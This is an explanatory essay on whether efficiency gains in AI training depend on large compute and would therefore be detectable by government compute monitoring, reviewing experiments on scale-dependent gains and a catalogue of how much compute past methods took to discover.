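# Whether Algorithmic Progress in AI Depends on Compute and So Stays Visible to Compute Monitoring

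## The argument and the terms it uses

Compute monitoring is the tracking of AI chips, data centres, power use and large training runs, either from outside a country or through inspections the country has agreed to. Compute means the computation that goes into AI models and the chips that supply it. Governments are interested in monitoring it because it is the most physical thing an AI developer needs. A large data centre can cover several football fields, cost billions of dollars and need its own cooling and power supply. Data and algorithms, which developers also need, are information. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) rates compute "high" on detectability and both data and algorithms "low". The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) bases its case for monitoring compute on the same contrast.

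An algorithm has no such footprint. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) observe in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a study for the research organisation RAND, that some of the most valuable ideas in the field are small enough to leak in an overheard phone call. Others, such as a subtle training trick, are "virtually invisible from outside an organization".

Suppose a state correctly counts every chip its rival owns, and the rival then finds a training method that does the same work with a third of the computation. The chip count stays the same, but the state's estimate of what its rival can train is now too low by a factor of three. Improvements like this contribute to algorithmic progress, which is the fall over time in the training compute needed for a given level of performance. Most published estimates put it at several-fold a year. The name is a little misleading because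 the usual measures include gains from better data, which the research group Epoch AI suspects account for most of the progress. Why, then, would counting chips give any warning of a better algorithm?

One answer is that algorithmic gains themselves depend on compute. Spelled out, the argument has four steps:

1. The largest algorithmic gains pay off only in large training runs.
2. Finding those gains, and confirming that they are real, takes a lot of experiment compute: compute spent on testing methods, as opposed to the final training run or serving users.
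3. That compute sits in clusters of chips that observers can find.
4. Observers can tell that something has changed early enough for a government to act on it. This is strategic warning.

Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, briefly states the chain up to step 3: researchers who want to prove an idea at the frontier need more compute, which makes them easier to detect.

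Steps 1 and 2 are claims about machine learning, and both can be true while step 3 or step 4 fails. For example, a method might take 500 chips and a month of work to confirm, which is a real compute requirement. But those chips could sit unnoticed in an ordinary commercial data centre, or the work could use a small part of a known 50,000-chip cluster without changing anything an outsider can see.

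The steps therefore need different kinds of evidence. Experiments that train old and new methods side by side at several sizes test step 1 for the early part of training, and studies of post-training test whether it also holds later. Evidence on step 2 comes from records of how much compute past discoveries took and from economic models of research with a fixed stock of chips. Chinese laboratories have worked with less compute than their American rivals, so their record helps test both step 1 and step 2. Steps 3 and 4 depend on what governments can detect through satellites, power data, informants and inspectors, and on how often they have been surprised despite having these sources.

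### Training compute and the stages of training

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) in a training run. A common rule of thumb for language models is six FLOP per adjustable parameter for each fragment of text the model trains on. Training a model with a billion parameters on about 17 billion fragments of text therefore takes roughly 10²⁰ FLOP.

Chip capacity is a rate, usually measured in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the capacity of one Nvidia H100 processor. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) puts an H100 at about 10¹⁵ operations per second. At full rate, a single chip would perform 10²⁰ FLOP in a little over a day. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP, the current frontier size according to Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, would take 10,000 chips almost four months at full rate,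 and longer in practice because chips rarely run at full rate. Much of the argument about visibility depends on where the important work falls between 10²⁰ and 10²⁶ FLOP.

In pre-training, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict text across a very large body of writing. Post-training then makes this text predictor useful through fine-tuning on examples of good answers, or through reinforcement learning, in which the developer rewards the model for answers that people prefer or that a program can check. Post-training used to take far less compute than pre-training, though Barnett warns that this may not last as developers devote more compute to reinforcement learning. Epoch AI points out that there is too little public data on post-training compute to work out a trend, so most measurements of algorithmic progress cover only pre-training. This is a serious gap because a rival's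 next unexpected advance could come from either stage.

### Compute-equivalent gain and effective compute

The standard measure of how much a new method improves on an old one is its compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times as much compute the old method needs to match the new one. If the old method needs 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP to reach a given performance level and the new one needs 10²⁰, the gain is 3×.

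Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, write this as a function, f, rather than a single number. Training with the old method on compute C gives the same performance as training with the new method on C / f(C). In the example, C is 3 × 10²⁰ and f(C) is 3, so the new method needs only 10²⁰. A function is useful because its value may differ at another C.

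Effective compute is the gain multiplied by the compute a developer uses. With a gain of 3, a run of 10²⁰ FLOP using the new method has an effective compute of 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP, the amount the old method would need to match it. Forecasters like this quantity because it combines progress in chips and algorithms in one number. *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model of how AI automation affects the economy, takes effective compute as its key input. It lists as one of its limitations that a single dimension of algorithmic progress cannot capture gains that differ across scales.

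An algorithmic gain is always relative to a particular old method and a particular measure of performance. For pre-training, the measure is usually loss, the model's error in predicting text, though Forethought remarks that nobody cares about loss for its own sake. If the old method levels off before it reaches the required performance, no amount of compute will let it match the new method, so the gain has no defined value. A model trained on the outputs of a stronger one, a process called distillation, appears to need very little compute, but only because the usual accounting leaves out the compute that went into the stronger model. Epoch AI notes that a developer cannot use distillation to surpass its best existing model just by counting the saving as extra effective compute.

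### Gains that shift the curve and gains that steepen it

An appendix to *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) separates two kinds of progress using a graph of performance against the logarithm of training compute. The graph simplifies the relationship to a straight line with a height and a slope.

A scale-independent gain changes only the line's height. The new line is parallel to the old one and shifted to the left, so a 3× gain at 10²⁰ FLOP is still a 3× gain at 10²⁴, where the new method matches what the old one would do with 3 × 10²⁴. Such gains make it less effective to monitor only large clusters, because a small hidden project gets the full benefit. They also weaken any fixed compute limit over time. Forethought discusses a proposed international agreement that would cap training runs at 10²⁴ FLOP. If methods improved threefold a year at every scale, after three years a run at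 the cap would match one that takes 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP today.

A scale-dependent gain changes the slope. Keep the 3× gain for a new-method run of 10²⁰ FLOP, but make the new line a quarter steeper than the old. The gain now grows with the fourth root of the size of the run:

gain = 3 × (compute used by the new method / 10²⁰)^¼

The gain is 30× at 10²⁴ FLOP but only 0.3× at 10¹⁶ FLOP, where the new method needs more than three times as much compute as the old one. The two methods are equally efficient a little above 10¹⁸ FLOP. A researcher whose experiments all fell below that point would have good reason to abandon the new method.

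These numbers are invented, but the pattern is plausible. Gundlach and colleagues report that the gain from the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, grows with scale. In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) define "compute-dependent" advances in much the same way, as advances that help little or even do harm at a baseline level of compute but help a great deal above it. They add that the benefit usually appears gradually rather than at a single threshold.

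*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) models an extreme case in which better algorithms raise capability proportionally, but only while the developer has enough training compute to use them. If compute stays fixed at T, capability eventually stops rising at T², however good the algorithms become. Step 1 would then hold almost without exception, and a rival with excellent ideas but few chips would be no threat. The same passage adds a qualification that matters for any country under export controls. Researchers who expected their compute to stay limited might get steadily better at exploiting small runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent. Past progress may therefore have favoured large scale partly because of who was doing the research and how much compute they had.

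### Finding a gain, realising it and observing it

Finding a gain means having the idea and establishing that it works. Realising it means training a model with the new method and getting the benefit. A third party may observe the gain at either stage or not at all. People often confuse finding, realising and observing, which makes the argument look stronger than it is.

Step 1 is about realising an advance, and it does not imply step 2. Sanderson and colleagues say explicitly that their label refers to where an advance is shown to work and delivers most of its benefit, and that researchers may well have first noticed the advance in a small experiment.

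Confirmation at large scale connects the two steps, because small tests mislead in both directions. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped pre-train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, on the many innovations that "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale." Gundlach and colleagues worry about the reverse error, in which a transformative method looks modest until someone tests it with a lot of compute. Epoch AI thinks reasoning training, which gets a model to work through a problem at length before answering, would plausibly have been a waste of time on a model the size of GPT-2 (2019). Forethought adds that large experiments make scale-dependent gains hard to miss, because even a clumsy implementation of a new method beats a well-tuned older one once the advantage is big enough. A developer with a lot of compute therefore relies less on good judgement about which ideas to pursue.

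All of this supports step 2 only for a country that makes its own discoveries, not for one that reads or steals them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues observe that a stolen training recipe is valuable only to someone with the compute, data and engineers to carry it out, so step 1 still holds after a theft. But the thief skips the search and any trace it would have left, leaving an observer with less time and only the later training run as evidence.

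Scher, citing Barnett's catalogue of past innovations, writes that researchers developed around half of them on less than the equivalent of eight H100s, which Scher calls "effectively undetectable". The catalogue covers the experiments in the original papers but leaves out failed attempts and most later tests at scale, so the true requirement was often higher. Sastry and colleagues think most large data centres are easy to identify in overhead imagery, though some may be underground or inside other industrial sites. But finding a data centre does not reveal which models are in it. The operator would have to report how it uses its machines, because two runs on the same chips could look identical from the air even if one used a much better method than the other.

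Step 4 adds a deadline. Langan Riekhof and Lin argue in *Anticipating and Navigating Strategic Technological Surprise* that once a technology is out, it may be too late to shape its uses or prepare for its effects, so a warning that arrives with the product is of little use. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its V3 and R1 models in December 2024 and January 2025, senior American policymakers from two administrations said they were surprised. The Cipher Brief's *Lessons for U.S. Intelligence from the 'DeepSeek Surprise'*, an opinion piece, argues that the signs had been public, because Chinese media had profiled the company since 2023 and private analysts had written about its abilities. How much the intelligence agencies knew is classified. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Chinese and Japanese models have since closed in on American ones faster than intelligence agencies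 anticipated. Neither account singles out a better algorithm as the cause, but they suggest that a government can have clues available and still get no useful warning.

Two objections challenge the argument's premises about machine learning. The first is that important ideas have come from small experiments. The Transformer's inventors, for example, trained their models on a single machine with eight GPUs. The second is that post-training can add a lot of capability with little compute, so a laboratory might greatly improve an existing model using a cluster too small for anyone to notice.

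## Training experiments on whether efficiency gains grow with compute

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) used results for 231 models in *Algorithmic progress in language models* to estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months, a gain of nearly 3× a year. Extrapolating from 2014 to 2023 gives their much-cited figure of 22,000×, though later papers usually attach it to 2012–2023, the period the dataset covers.

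How much a small hidden cluster could benefit from these gains depends on whether they were independent of scale, which the data could not settle. Ho and colleagues preferred a statistical model in which progress shifts the scaling curve without changing its slope, but versions in which the slope changed over time fitted almost as well. They call their extrapolation naive. Their dataset contains no evidence of a gain of even 10,000×, and they suspect that some recent innovations would do little for very small models.

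The estimate also relies on models that laboratories chose to train, and those choices were not random. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, explains how this could distort the result. Suppose a laboratory learns from small experiments that its methods are unusually good, and so decides to train on less data. An analyst who assumes that everyone's methods are equally good in a given year will see strong performance from a small dataset, underestimate the value of data and attribute too much of the improvement to the passage of time. Algorithmic progress then looks too fast. If laboratories with better methods tend to use more data, it looks too slow. In Whitfill's simulations, where true progress is 45% a year, moderate correlations between the quality of methods and the amount of data produce estimates of 93% in the first case and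 16.5% in the second.

Whitfill estimates, as a first pass, that the published rate is about nine times too high. Controlled experiments find that loss falls with training data to the power 0.37, while Ho and colleagues' regression implies a power of about 0.04. Whitfill warns that the two results could differ for many other reasons. A ninefold correction also looks too large for the estimate as a whole, because dividing the exponential growth rate by nine would shrink 22,000× to about 3×, less than controlled experiments have found from a single architecture change in tiny models.

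Ho has called the critique potentially devastating, but has since moved to a higher estimate. Writing for Epoch AI in 2026, Ho gave a best guess of 10× a year, with an 80% interval from 2× to 50×, this time including post-training. One piece of support is that OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as the much older GPT-3 but did far better on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, which implies a gain of 2–5× a year. Because the two models used similar amounts of compute, the comparison cannot show whether the gain would have been smaller in a smaller run.

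### Testing improvements one at a time

As a remedy, Whitfill suggests experiments in which the researcher, rather than the laboratory's commercial judgement, decides how much compute each method gets. Gundlach and colleagues did this. They began with ablations, in which they put one older component back into a modern model and measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same loss. Their test model was a Transformer with 3.6 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards.

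Most of the changes turned out to be worth little:

- Normalisation rescales the signals inside a network to keep training stable. Doing it before each layer's main computation instead of after gave a gain of 1.87×.
- Adam, the usual modern rule for adjusting a model's parameters, gave 1.67× over the older stochastic gradient descent.
- Rotary encoding, a way of representing each word's position in the text, gave 1.44×.
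- SwiGLU, a newer version of the simple function that each layer applies to its signals, gave 1.17×.
- Newer schedules for shrinking the size of the adjustments during training gave less than 1.05×.

The gains were even smaller in combination. Gundlach and colleagues built a "Retro Transformer" by reversing four design changes at once. Multiplying the separately measured effects predicts a 3.55× loss of efficiency, but the measured loss was 1.33×. They also compared the modern Transformer with an LSTM, the kind of network it replaced, and measured a gain of 7.9×, where multiplication predicts 21.7×. They attribute these gaps to the parts of a modern design suiting one another, so that an old part reduces efficiency more there than it did in its original design. They also found that papers introducing a method tend to report larger gains for it than later papers do. For both reasons, combining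 gains reported in the literature exaggerates progress.

At this scale, the switch from LSTMs and the later refinements together account for a gain of about 8×, which leaves much of the 22,000× gain unexplained.

### LSTMs and Transformers at different sizes

A long short-term memory network (LSTM) processes a text one fragment, or token, at a time and keeps a running memory of what it has read. A Transformer uses attention to compare each token directly with the earlier ones, and it can process all the tokens of a training text at once. Sanderson and colleagues argue that this is why scale matters. Attention adds a lot of computation, which grows with the square of the text's length, but it lets a developer with many processors use them all at once.

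Gundlach and colleagues trained both kinds of network at a range of sizes, with Transformers of 1.6 to 29 million parameters. Both learned from the same web text, and the researchers tuned the size of the training adjustments separately for each design. No model can predict text perfectly, so they subtracted an estimated minimum loss of 1.9 and looked at how fast the remainder fell with compute, C:

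- Transformer: excess loss ∝ C^−0.093
- LSTM: excess loss ∝ C^−0.067

Each tenfold increase in compute cuts the Transformer's excess loss by about 19% and the LSTM's by about 14%. This difference compounds, so the extra compute the LSTM needs to match the Transformer keeps growing as both scale up.

Suppose a method's efficiency gain grows as compute to the power 0.3. The gain is then about 8 times larger in a run with a thousand times more compute, and about 63 times larger with a million times more. A method worth 10× at 10¹⁶ FLOP would be worth about 630× at 10²². The fitted exponents imply similar growth. The Transformer's gain over the LSTM grows as the LSTM's compute to the power 0.28 (1 − 0.067/0.093), or as the Transformer's own, smaller compute to the power 0.39.

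Some of this growth appears within or close to the range of the experiments. The first version of the paper reported a gap of 6.3× near 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26× near 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. By contrast, the Retro Transformer, with an exponent of 0.089, improved with compute almost as fast as the modern one. The gains from the later refinements therefore look nearly independent of scale, and they also look small.

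Earlier research is mixed on whether architecture changes the slope. Gundlach and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Droppo and Elibol of speech models, which also found a steeper slope for Transformers than for LSTMs. But they cite a 2022 study by Bansal and colleagues, too, which compared several Transformer designs, including a hybrid with an LSTM, and found little difference in how fast the designs improved with data.

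### The Kaplan and Chinchilla rules

The second scale-dependent gain came from correcting a mistake about how to allocate compute. With a fixed amount of compute, a developer can train a larger model on less text or a smaller model on more. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended putting most of any increase into model size. Under their rule, a developer with ten times as much compute would train a model 5.4 times as large on 1.9 times as much text. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, who trained the Chinchilla model, found that model size and text should grow about equally, by a factor of roughly 3.2 each for the same tenfold increase.

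Gundlach and colleagues calculated the cost of the older rule without training any models. They assumed that a formula from the Chinchilla research is correct, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens:

loss = 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28 + 1.69

They then calculated the loss a developer would get by following the Kaplan rule, and the least compute that would give the same loss under the Chinchilla rule. The two rules are almost equally good around 10¹⁹ FLOP. Above that, the Kaplan developer trains on too little text and uses more compute than the Chinchilla rule would need, by a factor of about 1.2 at 10²⁰ FLOP, 3.7 at 1.3 × 10²² and 18 at 10²⁴.

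*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a February 2026 essay, suggests that Kaplan's mistake took so long to correct because it did little harm until training runs became very large, and because exposing it took a series of expensive runs. Both reasons fit the claim that some gains are hard to find without a lot of compute. But the episode also gives reason for caution about the LSTM experiments, because later researchers traced Kaplan's mistake partly to the small size of the models, and Gundlach and colleagues also extrapolate from small models.

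### How much the total depends on extrapolation

In the latest version of their paper, Gundlach and colleagues extend these results to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, which they take as the compute frontier in 2023. At that scale, switching from LSTMs to Kaplan-style Transformers contributes 352× and the Chinchilla correction 3.7×. The total gain is 3,360×, or about 2.1× a year since 2012, compared with only about 20× at 10¹⁶ FLOP. The paper divides up the 3,360× on a logarithmic scale because gains multiply. The two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of it, and a fixed 2× for mixture-of-experts models and 1.33× from later refinements account for nearly all the rest.

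This supports step 1 in that most of the gain needed larger runs than the smallest ones. But a single machine with eight H100s could perform 1.3 × 10²² FLOP in 19 days at full rate, or about seven weeks at 40% of it, so a developer could get the entire 3,360× gain without being detected by satellite. Monitoring benefits only if important gains keep growing between 10²² FLOP and the 10²⁶ of today's largest runs, and these experiments were far below that range. Nobody knows whether the Transformer has a successor with the same advantage in slope that the Transformer had over the LSTM, but if it does, the successor's gain would be about 36 times larger at 10²⁶ FLOP than at 10²².

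The estimated total has halved since the first version of the paper, which gave 6,930×. Gundlach and colleagues still give the older figure in their abstract for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, and commentary by Epoch AI and Forethought also relies on the first version. The revision barely changed the scale-dependent share, from 89% to 88%, but it raised the unexplained part of Ho and colleagues' 22,000× from about 3× to about 6.5×.

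The total is very sensitive to the difference between the two exponents. In the paper's sensitivity test, changing that difference by 25% in either direction, while holding the measured performance at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed, gives totals from 485× to 35,860×. Without holding that performance fixed, the range is 17× to 2.16 million×. In all these cases, the two scale-dependent changes still account for most of the measured progress.

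Epoch AI objects that the LSTM runs stopped below 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the extrapolation covers about five orders of magnitude. The slope could change somewhere along the way. There are reasons to expect errors in both directions:

- LSTMs may have had a raw deal. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers and very little time on LSTMs, and Gundlach and colleagues accept that better settings might narrow the gap. Stochastic gradient descent looked hopeless for Transformers until someone found settings that suited it.
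- The models read only 128 tokens at a time. Transformers probably do better against LSTMs on longer texts, so the test may understate their advantage.
- The largest runs in 2023 were much bigger than 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, because the paper's "frontier" is a trend line through notable models. Ho and colleagues put frontier runs at about 10²⁵ FLOP. The same fit would give a larger gain there, after an even longer extrapolation.

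*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* says the paper by Gundlach and colleagues shows "conclusively" that capability is not simply algorithms multiplied by compute. This conclusion is reasonable for the Transformer and Chinchilla changes but less clear for AI progress in general, because the experiments did not cover datasets or post-training, including the reinforcement learning behind recent reasoning models.

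### Why the measured rate depends on the baseline

When efficiency gains depend on scale, algorithmic progress has no single rate. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* gives an example in which the Transformer is N times as efficient as the LSTM at the scale of 2018 and 10N times as efficient at the scale of 2025. Even if nobody invents anything between those dates, an analyst who compares each year's largest model with an LSTM will record an extra tenfold improvement, because developers have made their models bigger.

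Gundlach and colleagues illustrate the same problem with a series of modern Transformers that use mixture-of-experts. The models' efficiency grows by 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but the same models show a constant 2× gain when measured against ordinary Transformers.

This helps explain why estimates of the Transformer's efficiency gain differ so much. Ho and colleagues' statistical model gives about 7×. Sanderson and colleagues get 20–50× from the original translation results, and the higher figure comes from comparing larger runs. Gundlach and colleagues' extrapolation gives 352×. The studies measure performance differently, but they also consider different amounts of compute.

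The measured rate of efficiency gains also depends on the accuracy target. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) found that the compute needed to classify images with 60% accuracy halved every 7.7 months. For 88% accuracy, close to the best available at the time, it halved in less than a month. An older method may need a huge amount of compute to reach a demanding target.

Forethought uses the first version of the LSTM results to estimate efficiency gains with and without growth in training compute. From 2017 to 2025, efficiency rises 21,400× if training runs grow as they did historically, but only 155× if they stay at 10¹⁸ FLOP. The doubling time lengthens from about 7 months to about 13, and most of the 155× comes from the switch to Transformers. This comparison doesn't show whether research would slow in the same way if all compute stopped growing, because researchers would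 then also have less compute for experiments.

If a state and its rival both know a method, and the method's gain grows predictably with compute, the state can predict most of that gain from an estimate of the rival's training compute. If the rival has an undisclosed method whose gain rises more steeply with compute, the state would be using the wrong curve, and its error would grow with the size of the rival's training runs.

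### Mixture-of-experts models

A mixture-of-experts model contains many sub-networks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. The model can therefore have a very large number of parameters while using only a small fraction of them for each token. An ordinary, or "dense", model uses all its parameters for every token.

Gundlach and colleagues did not train mixture-of-experts models, which are hard to get working at small sizes. They assumed a fixed 2× gain, based on earlier studies. *Towards Greater Leverage* (Tian, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found a larger gain that grows with scale. The researchers, at the Chinese company Ant Group, trained more than 300 models and measured how many times more compute a dense model needs to match a mixture-of-experts model. This ratio rose as a power law with both the training budget and the share of experts left idle. For a design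 that uses about 3% of its experts at a time, they predicted a gain of more than 7× at 10²² FLOP.

They tested the prediction by training a dense model with 6.1 billion parameters and a sparse model with 17.5 billion, of which it used only 0.85 billion per token, on the same trillion tokens. The sparse model reached a slightly lower loss and did slightly better on a set of tasks, with less than a seventh of the compute. This is one of the few direct comparisons near 10²² FLOP, which makes it a much stronger test than extrapolating from tiny models. But it confirms the size of the gain at only one scale, and the evidence that the gain grows with compute comes from fits to the smaller runs.

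*Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture-of-Experts*, which Forethought also discusses, puts the gain at 20× at only 10²⁰ FLOP. The two studies disagree about the size of the gain, but both find that it increases with compute. Replacing the fixed 2× with 7× would raise Gundlach and colleagues' total to nearly 12,000× and the scale-dependent share to about 97%. They reply that improved ways of scaling the number of experts may well be scale-dependent but fall outside the years they studied. So their 88% estimate of that share may be about right for the period up to 2023 and too low for later models.

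### Gains available in small runs

Sanderson and colleagues also looked for improvements that don't need a large training run by reviewing well-known innovations. They classed rotary encoding and layer normalisation, with efficiency gains of about 1.7× each, as compute-independent. They classed the Transformer and mixture-of-experts, whose gains they estimated at 7–11×, as compute-dependent. Their review therefore agrees with Gundlach and colleagues that the largest gains tend to need scale.

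They then tested five changes on two sizes of nanoGPT, a simple reproduction of OpenAI's GPT-2. Three affect attention. Sparse attention compares each token with only some of the earlier ones, multi-query attention shares part of the calculation to save memory, and FlashAttention does the same arithmetic while moving less data around the chip.

| Change to the baseline model | Gain at about 50 million parameters | Gain at about 110 million parameters |
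|---|---|---|
| Multi-query attention | 0.67× | 0.93× |
| Sparse attention | 0.52× | 0.96× |
| FlashAttention | 1.06× | 1.00× |
| Layer normalisation | 1.84× | 1.42× |
| Rotary encoding | 1.87× | 1.35× |
| FlashAttention, layer normalisation and rotary encoding together | 3.48× | 1.80× |

Sanderson and colleagues conclude that limits on hardware would not stop all progress, since the combined changes improved even the smaller model by almost 3.5×. That is right, but the 3.5× gain is weaker evidence than it appears. The combined gain fell by half when the model roughly doubled in size, which is unexpected for an improvement that doesn't depend on compute. The baseline also had no layer normalisation, which the original Transformer already used, so part of the 3.5× is not progress since 2017. And each run lasted 50,000 steps, while the full-size model needs about 600,000 to finish training,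 so some of the changes may only have sped up the early stages. Results for the two compute-dependent methods changed in the expected direction with model size, but neither method beat the baseline at either size.

Better data is a more serious challenge to step 1. An experiment published in September 2026 varied data and model design separately. For each year from 2019 to 2025, the researchers chose one openly published training recipe and one public collection of text. They trained models on different combinations of the two, using 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ FLOP, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, which a single H100 could perform in under three hours at full rate, moving from the 2019 data to the 2025 data gave a 12.0× gain, while the same change in recipe gave 3.7×.

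As in the ablations, the two gains do not multiply. Their product is 44×, but the measured joint improvement of 1.57× a year comes to only about 15× over six years. The experiment also starts after the switch to Transformers, so it leaves out the largest scale-dependent change. Many later innovations in model design were meant to keep very large runs stable and within memory limits, and they help little in a run of 10¹⁹ FLOP. The 3.7× is therefore probably a poor estimate of the gain from better model design at the frontier.

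Still, small training runs have clearly improved a lot. A project called nanochat now matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks after three hours of training on eight H100s. The run costs $73, compared with about $43,000 for the original in 2019. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* guesses that this 600-fold saving breaks down into 6× from cheaper hardware, 5× from better learning algorithms, 2.5× from software that uses the chips more fully and 8× from better data. The comparison favors nanochat, because its educational training text suits the tasks better than GPT-2's web pages did. But by this breakdown, the saving is still 100× without the cheaper hardware, at a scale far below anything that monitoring could detect.

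It is unclear how well gains from better data persist at larger scales. Small models have limited capacity and so benefit from carefully selected text, but large models can absorb much more, and strict filtering may leave them with too little data. Forethought cites *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, which claims that with enough compute it is best not to filter at all. By contrast, Gundlach and colleagues cite a comparison of datasets at 10²⁰ to 10²² FLOP in which the best new dataset gave a 10× gain, although most common web datasets were within 3× of one another.

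Epoch AI suspects that most measured progress comes from data, partly because developers have moved from raw web pages to spending billions of dollars on heavily processed and often AI-generated text aimed at the tasks they care about. Epoch AI also notes that models improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, which is hard to explain with methods that help only in larger runs.

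## How much compute it took to find new methods

Step 2 is about how much compute it takes to find a new method, and experiments on how much a method helps can't settle that. The most direct evidence comes from Barnett, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who estimated how much compute it took to develop 36 methods used to pre-train two well-known models.

### Barnett's catalogue of 36 methods

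The two models are Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Both were among the best open models when they came out, and their developers had published detailed accounts of how they trained them. Barnett listed methods the developers used in these models or in the earlier models they built on, regardless of how often other researchers cite those methods.

For each method, Barnett estimated two quantities from the original paper. Total operations is the combined training compute of every model in the paper, including ablations. Hardware capacity is the combined speed of the chips the researchers had. One can be large while the other is small, because a team can do a large calculation on a few chips over a long time, while some tests need hundreds of chips for a short time.

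The table gives some examples.

| Method | Year | FLOP in the original experiments | Capacity in H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding (splits text into fragments) | 2015 | 9.0 × 10¹⁸ | 0.02 |
| Transformer | 2017 | 4.0 × 10¹⁹ | 0.08 |
| Rotary encoding | 2021 | 9.6 × 10¹⁹ | 1 |
| PTD-P (spreads training over many chips) | 2021 | Negligible | 479 |
| FlashAttention | 2022 | 6.2 × 10²⁰ | 2.5 |
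| Chinchilla scaling rule | 2022 | 1.05 × 10²³ | Unknown |
| FP8-LM (trains with less precise numbers) | 2023 | 1.1 × 10²³ | 16 |
| Multi-token prediction (predicts several fragments at once) | 2024 | 3.9 × 10²³ | Unknown |

"Attention Is All You Need" introduced the Transformer using eight chips with a combined computing capacity less than a tenth of one H100's. A single H100 running at full rate could repeat all the training in the paper in about 11 hours.

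Nine of the 36 methods took negligible FLOP to develop. Most of these are faster ways of doing the same arithmetic, so researchers can check that the results are correct without training a whole model. But they may still need a large cluster to check that the method is faster. Developing PTD-P took a cluster equivalent to almost 480 H100s, even though it used negligible FLOP.

### How many methods a cap would have ruled out

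Barnett then asked whether researchers could still have developed the 36 methods under a limit on compute. Capping total operations at the amount used to train GPT-2 would have allowed about half of them, as would capping hardware at eight H100s. Barnett concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that rival states probably have enough chips for this kind of research despite American export controls.

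The hardware result is weaker than the one for total operations because Barnett could estimate hardware capacity for only 23 of the 36 methods. The 13 methods without an estimate include all eight from 2024 and ten of the twelve that took more than 10²² FLOP. The finding that eight H100s would have been enough for half the methods therefore mostly describes older research that used less compute.

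A small cluster can still do a lot if its owner is willing to wait. Eight H100s running at 40% of their full rate perform about 10²³ FLOP in a year, and 29 of the methods each took less than that in total to find. A few of those 29 would still need more chips because they are designed to coordinate large clusters, and a year is a long time to spend on one idea. But a cap on hardware alone slows research more than it limits which ideas a patient team can test.

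Barnett's count also gives every method the same weight, though the methods vary enormously in value. The Transformer and the Chinchilla rule account for most of the measured gain in pre-training efficiency. Researchers could have developed the Transformer under either cap. The Chinchilla experiments took about 2,600 times as many operations as those in the Transformer paper. That is far above the GPT-2 cap, and eight H100s running at 40% of their full rate would have needed just over a year to complete them.

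The Chinchilla researchers probably could not have relied on tiny runs alone. The old and new rules perform almost equally well at around 10²⁰ FLOP, so a comparison at that size would have found little worth reporting. A team trying to use less compute might have spotted the trend with a tenth as much, but probably not with a thousandth.

The two most valuable entries in the catalogue support opposite answers to step 2, because one took less compute than a modern chip provides in a day and the other took a large cluster.

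### Newer methods took more compute

The catalogue also contains evidence that finding new methods is getting more expensive. Excluding methods with negligible FLOP, Barnett finds that total operations per method grew 2.53× a year, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.86–3.38×. Hardware capacity grew 2.14× a year. Cheaper chips explain only part of this growth, since the computation a dollar buys grew only about 1.3× a year.

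If the trends continue to 2028, finding the median new method will take about 1,000 H100s and 10²⁴ FLOP, which is about a month of computing at 40% of the chips' peak speed. Barnett thinks caps at these levels might well slow algorithmic progress, even though they would be 10 to 100 times below the hardware and operations used to train frontier models in 2025.

Seven of the eight methods from 2024 took more than 6 × 10²² FLOP to find, while half of the methods in the catalogue took less than 10²¹. But all but one of the eight came from DeepSeek or Meta, the developers of the two models Barnett started from. Barnett warns that developers tend to cite their own work. That tendency also affects the trend in compute, because a company about to train a large model tests methods at a size relevant to that model, whether or not the methods are new.

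One of the 2024 entries is explicitly a confirmation of an earlier result, DeepSeek's test of "fill-in-the-middle" training, in which a model learns to supply a missing passage. Other researchers had published the method two years before. The trend is probably rising both because new ideas take more compute and because more of the later entries are tests by companies preparing to use an idea.

A few ideas appear in the catalogue at two stages. Rotary encoding took 9.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP to introduce in 2021, and researchers who adapted it to longer texts in 2023 used about 100 times more. Compute for research on training with 8-bit numbers rose from 5.5 × 10²¹ to 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP in a little over a year. But DeepSeek used only about 30% more compute than the original researchers for fill-in-the-middle, and less than half as much for multi-token prediction. These are too few cases for a general rule,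 and the later papers often changed the method as well as testing it.

The trend may also overstate how much compute discovery requires. Barnett finds that researchers with more hardware tend to use more operations. They may be running larger experiments because they have the hardware, and because reviewers and colleagues find large experiments more convincing.

### Failed experiments and wasted compute

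Published papers usually describe what worked, so Barnett's totals leave out failed attempts. They also leave out most later tests at scale and the earlier research that each method built on. The catalogue includes no unpublished discoveries from closed laboratories such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whose methods may have quite different compute requirements.

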